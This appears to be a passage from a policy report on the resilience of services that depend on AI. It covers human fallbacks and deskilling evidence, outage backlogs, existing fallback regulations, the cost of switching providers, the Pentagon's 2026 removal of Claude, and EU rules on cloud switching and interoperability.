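Shelby calls a dependency "substitutable" if a firm could switch to another model or provider in an acceptable time, "degradable" if the service could go back to fixed rules or manual work, and "irreducible" if it could do neither. A dependency can become irreducible without anyone deciding that it should. In another of Shelby's examples, a company's AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed call centre as the fallback. Every cut to the call centre saves money but weakens the fallback a little, until the remaining staff could no longer take the calls if the assistant failed.

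### Why human oversight is not a fallback

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can disregard or override an output, or stop the system. A person with these powers may still be unable to do the AI's work.

Part of the problem is time. A nurse who takes one minute to check an AI's triage decision can check 60 patients an hour. If assessing a patient from scratch takes eight minutes, the same nurse can assess seven. The nurse can stop the AI at any moment, but more than 50 patients an hour would then go unassessed.

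Noticing that an answer looks wrong also takes different skills from producing the right one, and is easier. Many people can spot a bad translation from a language they could not translate themselves. Shelby argues that human oversight protects a service only if the people are actually on the staff, can still work without the AI, and do so often enough to stay able. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", even if it appears in the firm's records.

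Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve every action an AI agent takes. If firms drop that step, their staff will see even less of the work they might have to take over.

### Skill loss in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it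 in the three months afterwards.

The study was observational, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long each inspection took. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more of them were men, though the decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

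*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, likewise treats results from studies designed this way as signals that need further testing.

In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had AI at all. Unless the tool made them worse even while it was helping them, something else probably lowered the rate in those months, such as a change in the patients or the workload. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the numbers differently, suggesting that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefits because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at finding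 adenomas without it.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, doctors might cope with an outage better than the headline result suggests, because their attention could return within days.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent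 afterwards, but the gain over the starting rate disappeared once the team accounted for which doctors had done the procedures.

The Norwegian trial used a pre-planned comparison and included far more procedures than the Polish study, so it deserves more weight. But it had no control group, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Its margin of error for experienced doctors also includes a fall to roughly 23 per cent. Serious skill loss within a few months now looks less likely than it did in 2025, but a moderate loss is still possible.

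### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments can show cause and effect more clearly, though most are short and use simple tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant for about 15 minutes. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used it got 71 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent for the others.

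Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no loss. They had 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnose a company's business problem, some of them with AI, and then answer questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than the rest, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The questions concerned the same problem, so the AI may simply have helped people understand it. Participants could earn up to about $18 for good answers, including those given without AI, while Liu and colleagues paid a flat fee. The Argentine set-up is more realistic in that respect, because a nurse in an outage has a strong reason to try hard.

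Learners seem to be at greater risk than people who already know the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with unfamiliar programming tools. According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The gap was widest on finding and fixing errors, which a fallback team would have to do if an AI had written faulty software.

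How people use the AI also matters. In the study by Liu and colleagues, those who mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints got 76 per cent. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split, and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports another in an experiment with logic puzzles. People chose how to use the AI in these studies, so those who asked for answers may already have been less keen to learn.

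*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues randomised which design of AI assistant high-school students used to practise mathematics. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower in exams without it, while those whose AI tutor gave only hints had no such loss. A hospital could therefore protect its staff's ability to work without AI partly through the software it buys, for example by choosing a system that has trainees enter their own judgement before they see the AI's.

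Two studies of people at work are closer to a real outage. Yao reports that when a call centre's AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. Autor and colleagues ran a three-month trial with patent lawyers. According to the newsletter The Signal, it covered 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, and those given AI did better than the rest even on a final task without it. Senior lawyers accounted for the gain. Junior lawyers given AI did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, which Autor and colleagues interpret as AI speeding up learning for some and replacing it for others.

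Students can also benefit from using AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment with about 100 law students. Those who had used AI to study the legal materials then wrote a better analysis without it. Reyes found that students who had AI explain concepts still wrote better without it a week later, while those who had it write their text lost the improvement.

None of this evidence covers the situation regulators should worry about most, a sudden outage after ten years of heavy use. But it suggests that a fallback could seem reliable for a long time because some staff learned the job before AI. If 5 per cent of a hospital's nurses leave each year and all their replacements train with AI, 60 per cent of the original nurses will remain after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty. A test of the fallback in 2027 would mostly measure the skill of people who will have retired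 by the 2040s.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

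This is a bad sign for AI fallbacks, because the jobs that organisations give to language models are almost entirely that kind of thinking. Triage, for example, has no equivalent of the hand movements that pilots remember so well.

How control returns to people also matters. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood what was happening and held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots had the training to fly by hand, but they had to take over without warning, at night, with unreliable instruments. An AI outage that begins during a cyber-attack could put hospital staff in a similar position.

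### How a three-day outage becomes a month of delay

Suppose a regional health service uses AI to assess 100 specialist referrals a day. If the AI goes down, staff can assess only 20 a day. After a three-day outage, 300 referrals have arrived and staff have assessed 60, leaving 240 waiting. When the AI returns, the service can assess 110 a day, but 100 of those are new referrals, so it clears the backlog at ten a day and takes 24 days to finish.

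In general, with *D* cases arriving each day, staff able to handle *h* of them, an outage of *T* days and *s* spare places a day afterwards:

backlog = (*D* − *h*) × *T*

days to clear it = backlog ÷ *s*

| Cases staff can handle per day | Backlog after three days | Days to clear, 10 spare places a day | Days to clear, 30 spare places a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | 24 | 8 |
| 50 | 150 | 15 | 5 |
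| 80 | 60 | 6 | 2 |

Having spare capacity after the outage is as valuable as having staff to handle cases during it. A service with 30 spare places a day and staff who can handle only 20 cases recovers almost as fast as one with 10 spare places and staff who can handle 80. The health service could get those 30 places if its staff kept assessing 20 referrals a day by hand after the AI came back.

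The software could probably process 240 referrals in minutes. The limit of 110 a day more likely comes from the doctors who sign off its recommendations, or from the number of clinic appointments. In that case, renting more computing power would not shorten the delay.

The backlog would also grow without end if outages came too close together. A three-day outage and the recovery from it take 27 days, so if one happened every three weeks, each would start before the backlog from the last had cleared.

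Average delays can hide the worst harm. If 15 of each day's referrals are urgent, 20 places are enough for all of them, as long as staff can tell which ones they are. The AI had been sorting referrals by urgency, so the service would need a crude substitute, such as a box for the referring doctor to tick for urgent cases.

### Fallbacks that governments already require or support

American aviation has one of the clearest examples of a deliberate fallback. Most aircraft now navigate by GPS, whose faint satellite signals are easy to jam. They used to follow radio beacons on the ground, called VORs. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration decided to close about a third of these beacons and keep around 590 as a "minimum operational network". An aircraft at least 5,000 feet above the ground should be able to pick up a beacon almost anywhere in the 48 contiguous states, and should always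 be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS.

In 2011, the FAA put the cost of running its 967 beacons at more than $110 million a year. At the same cost per beacon, running 590 would cost about $67 million a year. The FAA runs them itself, so individual airlines don't have to decide whether a backup is worth paying for.

When GPS was unreliable around Dallas for nearly two days in October 2022, flights continued with some rerouting because there were other ways to navigate. VOR radio beacons were only part of the backup, since controllers also had radar and many airliners have other navigation equipment. The beacons also can't help every aircraft, because the FAA allows some aircraft with advanced GPS receivers to fly without a VOR receiver.

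The FAA has been less demanding about pilots' skills. In 2013, after an analysis found more errors in manual flying, it encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. This adds little expense because the pilots are already in the cockpit. But in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew manually, so it could hardly judge whether its advice was working.

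Few Swedes carry cash, and a card payment normally needs a data connection to the customer's bank. To prepare for outages, the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, set 1 July 2026 as the date by which people should be able to buy essentials such as food, fuel and medicine by card without that connection. The shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns, so somebody has to bear the loss if the customer's account is empty. If one payment in 200 failed, the loss would be about half a per cent of sales during the outage, which seems a small price for letting people buy food. The scheme does not help shops that have no electricity.

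A law can require a fallback plan without requiring that the service itself continue, as US health rules show. The security rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to have an "emergency mode operation plan". The plan must keep the processes that protect patients' electronic data running, but the rule doesn't specify how many patients the hospital must be able to treat. In 2016, the US health department's inspector general reported that almost all the hospitals it surveyed had written plans for losing their electronic records. More than half had suffered an unplanned disruption, and about a quarter of those said that it had delayed care. In January 2025, the department proposed that organisations have procedures to restore critical systems within 72 hours. In the example above, a 72-hour outage left a backlog of 240 cases.

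Congress has paid for research into protecting the power grid but has not required operators to act on it. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three electricity companies. Engineers restored supply within hours by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the old switches were still there and they knew how to use them. The outage might have lasted longer on a more thoroughly modernised grid. An American law passed in 2019 authorised $10 million for a two-year pilot in which national laboratories would work with volunteer companies to study whether manual and non-digital controls could protect the grid from such attacks.

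### Breeden's questions about recovery

In June 2026, Breeden asked whether banks and other regulated firms need stronger ways to recover their core systems. The question was about cyber-attacks, but it also applies to AI.

One question is whether key firms should have completely separate "fail-over" systems, which take over when the main ones stop. Separation matters because many backups copy the main system continuously, including any corrupted file or faulty update. For a bank that uses AI, a separate system would need a different model, on a different cloud, with its own staff login. This system would be expensive, and it would have to stay idle or do only minor work for most of the year.

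Another question is whether firms should be able to rebuild a compromised system quickly from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. A bank could do this with its own software if it kept clean copies offline. It could not rebuild a model that it reaches only through a developer's API, because it has no copy. If the developer had been hacked, the bank would have to wait for it to restore service. A bank could store an open-weight model for this purpose, though it would also need suitable chips and would have to test the model on its own work beforehand.

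Breeden also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, and cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme. The National Bank of Ukraine launched it in December 2022, when Russian attacks on the grid were causing long blackouts. Banks agreed to keep a shared network of branches open, with generators and backup communications, and to let one another's customers withdraw cash there.

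Arrangements like this work when the helpers don't depend on whatever has failed. The Ukrainian branches could help because they had their own electricity. If forty banks lost the same AI model, a promise to serve one another's customers would help little unless some of them could work without the model. A regulator could therefore pay a few banks or hospitals to maintain a strong fallback for everyone, much as grid operators pay some power stations to stand ready. This would cost less than giving every organisation a complete fallback.

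### What an AI fallback rule would specify

NIS2 already requires many organisations to plan for recovery, but an organisation can meet this general duty without knowing how much work its staff could do if AI were unavailable. A workable rule for AI would need to set a minimum level of service, a time limit, a staffing level and a schedule of drills.

The minimum service should be defined by what people receive, as it is for the FAA's beacon network. For the health service, the minimum might be that staff assess every urgent referral on the day it arrives, and at least 50 referrals a day in total. The right level depends on the function. An ambulance service probably could not justify leaving any emergency call unanswered, but a tax office could stop sending reminders for a week.

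The time limit covers how soon the fallback must start and how long it must last. Most AI outages so far have lasted hours, but a regulator's order cut Italy off from ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. Staff can cope for a day by skipping breaks and cancelling leave, but not for a month. British financial regulators already make each firm set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that it could tolerate. Shelby would extend this to accuracy, so that a firm decides in advance how inaccurate a model can become before it counts as failed. The firm could check this by regularly testing the model on cases with known answers.

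Fallback staffing has to cover each shift, since a hospital with 40 trained nurses may have only three of them on duty at four in the morning. The rule should also prevent double counting. A hospital might name the same ten nurses as the fallback for triage, bed planning and prescription checks. If all three functions used one model and it failed, the ten nurses would have to do all three jobs at once.

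In a drill, staff would do the work without AI while someone counted the cases and checked the answers. The organisation would have to switch off everything that depends on the model assumed to have failed, including any AI that writes notes or translates, or the drill would overstate how well staff cope. It could run large drills at quiet times and use the results to estimate how staff would perform at busy times, though tired people under pressure would probably do worse than the estimate. Some drills should come without warning.

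Regulators should collect measured results from drills as well as written plans. In the American hospital survey, which relied on self-reporting, nearly all hospitals said they had a plan. If a health authority knew how many referrals each region assessed in its last drill, it could add up the figures to see how many the whole country could assess without AI.

### Objections to a fallback rule

The most common objection is cost, which depends mainly on whether the fallback staff have other work. Suppose one person can assess four referrals a day by hand. Assessing 50 a day would take 13 people, who at €60,000 each would cost €780,000 a year if they only waited for outages. If they had other duties and practised for half a day a month, the practice would take 78 working days a year, or about €21,000 of their time. This cheaper arrangement works only if they can drop their other duties during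 an outage and the hospital hasn't used AI to cut their jobs, though such savings are often the reason for buying the AI.

Nobody knows whether half a day a month is enough. The studies of doctors, programmers and students don't measure how fast skill fades over years or how much practice prevents it. A health authority could find out by assigning some hospitals to monthly drills and others to quarterly ones, then comparing how their staff perform. Until the results are in, it would be sensible to start with frequent drills and reduce them if staff keep their skills.

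A harder objection is that people may do the job worse than the AI, so that both drills and fallbacks harm patients. Suppose the AI misses 2 urgent referrals in 100 and staff miss 5. This difference doesn't matter during an outage, because without staff the referrals would not be assessed at all. In a drill, staff can assess a sample of referrals first, and the hospital can compare their answers with the AI's before anyone acts on them. This keeps the drill from harming patients, and the disagreements help reveal faults in the AI.

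The objection is strongest when the AI still works but has a flaw. If the flaw doubled the AI's misses to 4 in 100, it would still miss fewer than the staff, and it could handle five times as many referrals. Switching it off would then do more harm than leaving it on, unless the flaw affected one group of patients particularly badly or an attacker could exploit it. Requiring every organisation to use its fallback whenever a model became less accurate would therefore be a mistake. Organisations need to be able to switch, and they need figures from their drills to help them decide when.

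Some work is too fast or too large for people to take over. A bank that screens five million payments a day could not replace its AI with human reviewers, because it would need more than 10,000 of them, each checking one payment a minute for eight hours. It could instead use fixed rules that hold only the largest payments to new recipients and let the rest through. If the rules held one payment in 5,000, three people could review the 1,000 held each day. Some fraud would get through, so the bank would have to decide in advance how much fraud it could accept and for how long.

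Some other fast systems can stop safely. A trading firm, for example, can cancel its orders and wait, at some cost to itself. A power grid can't stop, but its operators balanced supply and demand with simpler automatic controls long before AI, and they can keep those controls in working order. Fallbacks will be hardest to provide for functions that only AI made possible, such as defending a network against attacks that change every few seconds. These functions have no older method to preserve, so the only realistic fallback may be a second AI system.

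## Switching and interoperability: whether users can leave a provider

A second AI system works as a fallback only if users can move their work to it in time. Portability means users can take their data and settings away from a provider. Interoperability means systems from different providers can work together or stand in for one another. Neither guarantees substitutability, which also requires the replacement to do the job well enough. A hospital might be able to download all its patient data in a standard format and send the same requests to a rival's model, but still be unable to replace its AI triage because the rival's model misses too many strokes.

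### What a change of model involves

Suppose that the company behind a hospital's triage software wants to replace model A with model B. The table shows what it can keep.

| Part of the system | What carries over | What the company has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Most of the code, if both models accept requests in the same format | Logins, usage limits and error handling |
| Prompts (written instructions to the model) | The text | Wording that worked only because of model A's habits |
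| Fine-tuning (extra training on the company's own examples) | The examples | The training, because the result is usually a version of model A |
| Connected tools, such as patient records | The tools | Permissions, and checks that model B uses them correctly |
| Tests | Past cases with known answers | Every test, on model B |
| Regulatory approval | Some of the paperwork | Any assessment that relied on model A's results |
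| Staff experience | Knowledge of triage | Knowledge of which mistakes to expect |

Connecting software to a new provider can take just an afternoon. Many AI companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may need little more than a new address and password. Prompts are harder to move, because two models can interpret the same instruction differently. If both are told to "be cautious" when sorting patients, model A might send one in ten to the urgent queue and model B one in four. Switching from A to B would then make the queue two and a half times as long, without causing a software error.

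Testing takes longest when the mistakes that matter are rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misses fewer than one stroke in 1,000, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 stroke cases and find no misses. Collecting the cases could take years, but the company could reuse them for every later model. A good set of test cases may be the most valuable thing a customer can take to a new provider.

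Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a "substantial modification" to a system will require a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Replacing the model would probably count as a substantial modification. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices get some planned changes approved in advance. A similar procedure could let a software company have a second model approved before it needs to switch.

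In a hypothetical case, the interface might take two days, the tools and the prompts two weeks each, testing six weeks and approval ten. If the company did these one after another, the move would take just over 20 weeks. Perfect technical standards would remove the work on the interface and tools, which is a little over a tenth of the total. Testing and approving model B in advance would remove 16 weeks, though the company would have to repeat some of that work whenever model B changed.

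The hospital usually can't do any of this itself, because the software company chooses the model.

### What agent protocols standardise

An AI agent must connect to the records, calendars and other software it works with. If every model needs its own connector for every tool, three models and 20 tools require 60 connectors. With a common standard, each model and each tool needs only one, which reduces the total to 23.

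Anthropic released a standard of this kind, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Google's Agent2Agent protocol covers messages between agents. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now hosts both protocols, which makes it harder for any one company to close them to rivals.

The protocols standardise how a model requests a patient's record but not what it does with the record. Model B might request the right records in the wrong order, or pause for approval where model A went ahead. An agent may also have stored notes on past work that the old provider doesn't let customers export. So the protocols make it much cheaper to connect a new model, but the company still has to check that it does the job.

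### Downloadable models as an exit

A user of an open-weight model can move the same model, with the same fine-tuning, from one cloud to another or onto their own computers. The model's answers should stay nearly the same, so much of the earlier testing remains valid. The developer also can't take back a version the user has already downloaded. Open weights therefore protect users well against a hosting company's failure, a steep price rise or the developer's bankruptcy.

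The user still needs somewhere to run the model. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which is most of the memory in a server with eight large AI chips. A district hospital probably wouldn't buy such a server just for emergencies, but a group of hospitals might share one. Licences can also be an obstacle. The Financial Stability Board points out that some developers publish a model's weights but restrict how people may use them.

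Open weights help most when the user chooses them from the start. A hospital that depends on a closed model can't download that model when leaving the provider. It has to switch to a different model and repeat all the testing, and the new model may share some of the old one's mistakes.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which gives some evidence of how long a forced exit takes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until shortly before the order, it was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The Department of Defense wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

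On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months to phase it out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 6 March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That made the deadline 2 September.

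Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first halted the measures and then, on 27 August, ruled mostly for Anthropic, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The judge accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

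The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the department's decision, and on 25 September it upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had still not decided on the request in late November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

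MeriTalk reports that the split rulings in the spring kept Anthropic out of defence contracts but let it continue working with other agencies. The Pentagon therefore went on removing Claude during the litigation.

### How long the exit took and what it cost

Replacements were available quickly. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. At the end of August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

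Moving the work took much longer. In March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products it was using for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, after the deadline, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. He also said that Maven, the intelligence and targeting platform run by Palantir, had moved months earlier, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

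The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026), so the exit had taken about seven months. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits the September deadline. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

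None of these accounts gives a total cost. The best detail is in a March Reuters report published by Air Force Times (2026). Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because it contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers expected to lose agents they had made. One contractor's chief executive estimated that recertifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Most of the classified work moved in about six months, so either the estimate was too high or the department found a faster route.

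Legal uncertainty also slowed the change. Reuters reported that some staff were delaying it, and that a chief information officer at a federal agency expected a settlement before the deadline. If that agency had left promptly, it could have had to pay to move twice.

It is hard to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had an interest in the change looking successful. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours on government systems, but the complaint was mostly about features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents. Comparing analysts' speed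 and accuracy before and after the move would provide better evidence.

### How far the case applies to other users

Switching providers was in some ways unusually hard for the Pentagon, because software on classified networks has to pass strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on those networks takes months. A hospital would not face those reviews, but it would have its own clinical tests.

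In other ways the job was unusually easy. The department had six months' notice and required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the removal, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Rivals were eager to win the Pentagon, a very large customer, and most of their other customers weren't asking for extra capacity at the same time. A hospital whose provider failed overnight would have none of these advantages.

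Claude was also less deeply embedded than future systems may be. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting freely. Replacing agents that do much of an organisation's work may therefore take longer than the seven months. Kahn also worried that people would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Capital Brief reported that defence technology companies were already replacing Claude within about a week of the order. According to Reuters, the department also told contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic. Most civilian regulators lack this way of discovering indirect dependence, but the department used it only after deciding to leave Anthropic.

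Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. A government that can't easily switch providers has a strong reason to stop its current one from withdrawing, and the department's earlier threats show how few options it had. It warned Anthropic that it might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

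### The EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services and similar online computing a right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that a faster move is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch, including for transferring the customer's data out.

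Ending these data transfer charges will help customers move stored data more than it will help them switch AI providers. At 8 cents a gigabyte, a hospital moving 500 terabytes of scans would save €40,000. It would save only 40 cents on a million written triage assessments of 5 kilobytes each, which total 5 gigabytes. The largest cloud providers had already begun waiving these fees in 2024 for customers who leave completely.

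It is less clear whether the Act covers AI models. It applies to services that give customers on-demand access to shared computing resources, and a model behind an API arguably fits that description. The right to export data excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so a developer could probably hand over a customer's training examples but keep the fine-tuned model. A hospital replacing its triage model would most need equivalent results from the new provider, but the old provider's duty to help customers get them applies only to basic infrastructure, such as rented servers and storage.

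### Exit plans under DORA

DORA covers AI models more directly, because a bank that buys access to a model is buying an ICT service. The firm needs an exit plan for each service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and let the firm leave without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The firm must also test it sufficiently and review it periodically. These duties have applied since January 2025, whether or not the authorities have designated the provider.

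A serious test of a bank's plan to switch models would run the replacement on a sample of the bank's real work, because a written statement that other models exist shows very little about how long the bank would need to adopt one. Even a well-tested plan can fail if many banks choose the same alternative.

### The Digital Markets Act and the British cloud investigation

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first gatekeepers in cloud computing. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* states that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to leave, and that large investments in AI services reinforce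 the two companies' position.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to improve data portability and let users switch between software services offered through their clouds, as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). If they don't comply, they can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. A separate investigation into how well the DMA can regulate cloud computing is still open.

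The designations cover the cloud services, not AI models in general. They might help a bank that wants to switch models within Amazon's cloud, depending on how the Commission applies the rules to models sold there. They give no new rights to a bank that buys models directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

An investigation of cloud services by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), completed in July 2025, found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year, and that data-transfer fees and technical differences made it harder to leave. The investigation recommended that the CMA consider using its newer powers over digital markets to investigate Amazon and Microsoft. The recommendation did not itself place any duties on the companies. It also covered only cloud services, so it would not directly help a hospital replace an AI model.

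Switching rates may be low because customers are trapped or because they are satisfied. A real trial that measured the time and money needed to move would give better evidence of how easily customers can replace a provider than the switching rate does.

### Whether rivals have enough capacity

A customer with a right to leave and a tested replacement still needs the replacement to have room. Suppose one AI provider handles half of a country's requests and two rivals handle a quarter each. If the largest fails, each rival must double its output at once. In general, if the failed provider had a share *s* of the market, the others must increase their output by

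*s* / (1 − *s*).

The last column of the table assumes that the remaining providers can handle a fifth more requests than usual.

| Failed provider's share | Increase needed from the rest | Share of all requests they can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 400% | 24% |

A shortage does not have to interrupt critical functions. If one request in ten supports a critical function, the provider with half the market was handling critical work equal to 5 per cent of all requests. Its two rivals have spare capacity for 10 per cent, so they could take all the critical work if they put it ahead of other displaced requests. They would need to know beforehand which customers qualify. American telephone networks already give priority in this way to calls from registered emergency officials.

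Hospitals could also pay a rival provider to reserve capacity for emergencies. But if 100 hospitals do this with the same provider, it might sell the same spare capacity many times over. A regulator could ask each provider how much emergency capacity it has promised and how much it has.

The size of the shortage also depends on its cause. A fire destroys chips, but a bankruptcy or a regulator's order leaves them intact. A cloud company could then load a rival's model onto the idle chips, perhaps within hours or days, if it had already agreed terms with the rival. Building a new data centre would take far longer.

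Preparing for the largest provider's failure costs less when the market is less concentrated. In the example, the two smaller rivals would need spare capacity equal to half the country's normal demand. With four equal providers, the total spare capacity needed falls to a third of normal demand, and with ten it falls to a ninth. This is one argument for limiting a provider's market share.

### When interoperability spreads a failure

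Of the sources of systemic risk that Cecchetti and colleagues list, interoperability can reduce one, the lack of substitutes, while adding to another, interconnectedness.

Automatic switching can spread an outage from one provider to the others. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the provider with half the market fails and software instantly divides its customers' requests between the two rivals. Each rival then receives 50 per cent of the country's requests but can handle only 30 per cent. If the rivals turn away the excess, the country keeps 60 per cent of its service. If they crash under the load, it loses all of it. Switching in stages, with critical functions first, would be slower for some customers but much safer.

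The safest kinds of interoperability keep systems separate until someone needs to switch. Examples include common formats for requests and exported data, or a backup model that a hospital has tested but not connected to its main one. These make it easier to replace a model without creating a direct path for faults to spread between models.

Live connections between agents are riskier. Suppose a hospital's triage agent sends an ambulance service's agent a list of patients who need urgent transfer, and the second agent reserves vehicles for them. If a faulty update makes the first agent mark every patient as urgent, the second will run out of vehicles, even though it comes from another company and is working correctly. Such failures could also spread between sectors. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a failed AI system in an energy grid or telecoms network could paralyse digital payments and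 trading. Common protocols make these links cheaper to build, so organisations will probably build more of them.

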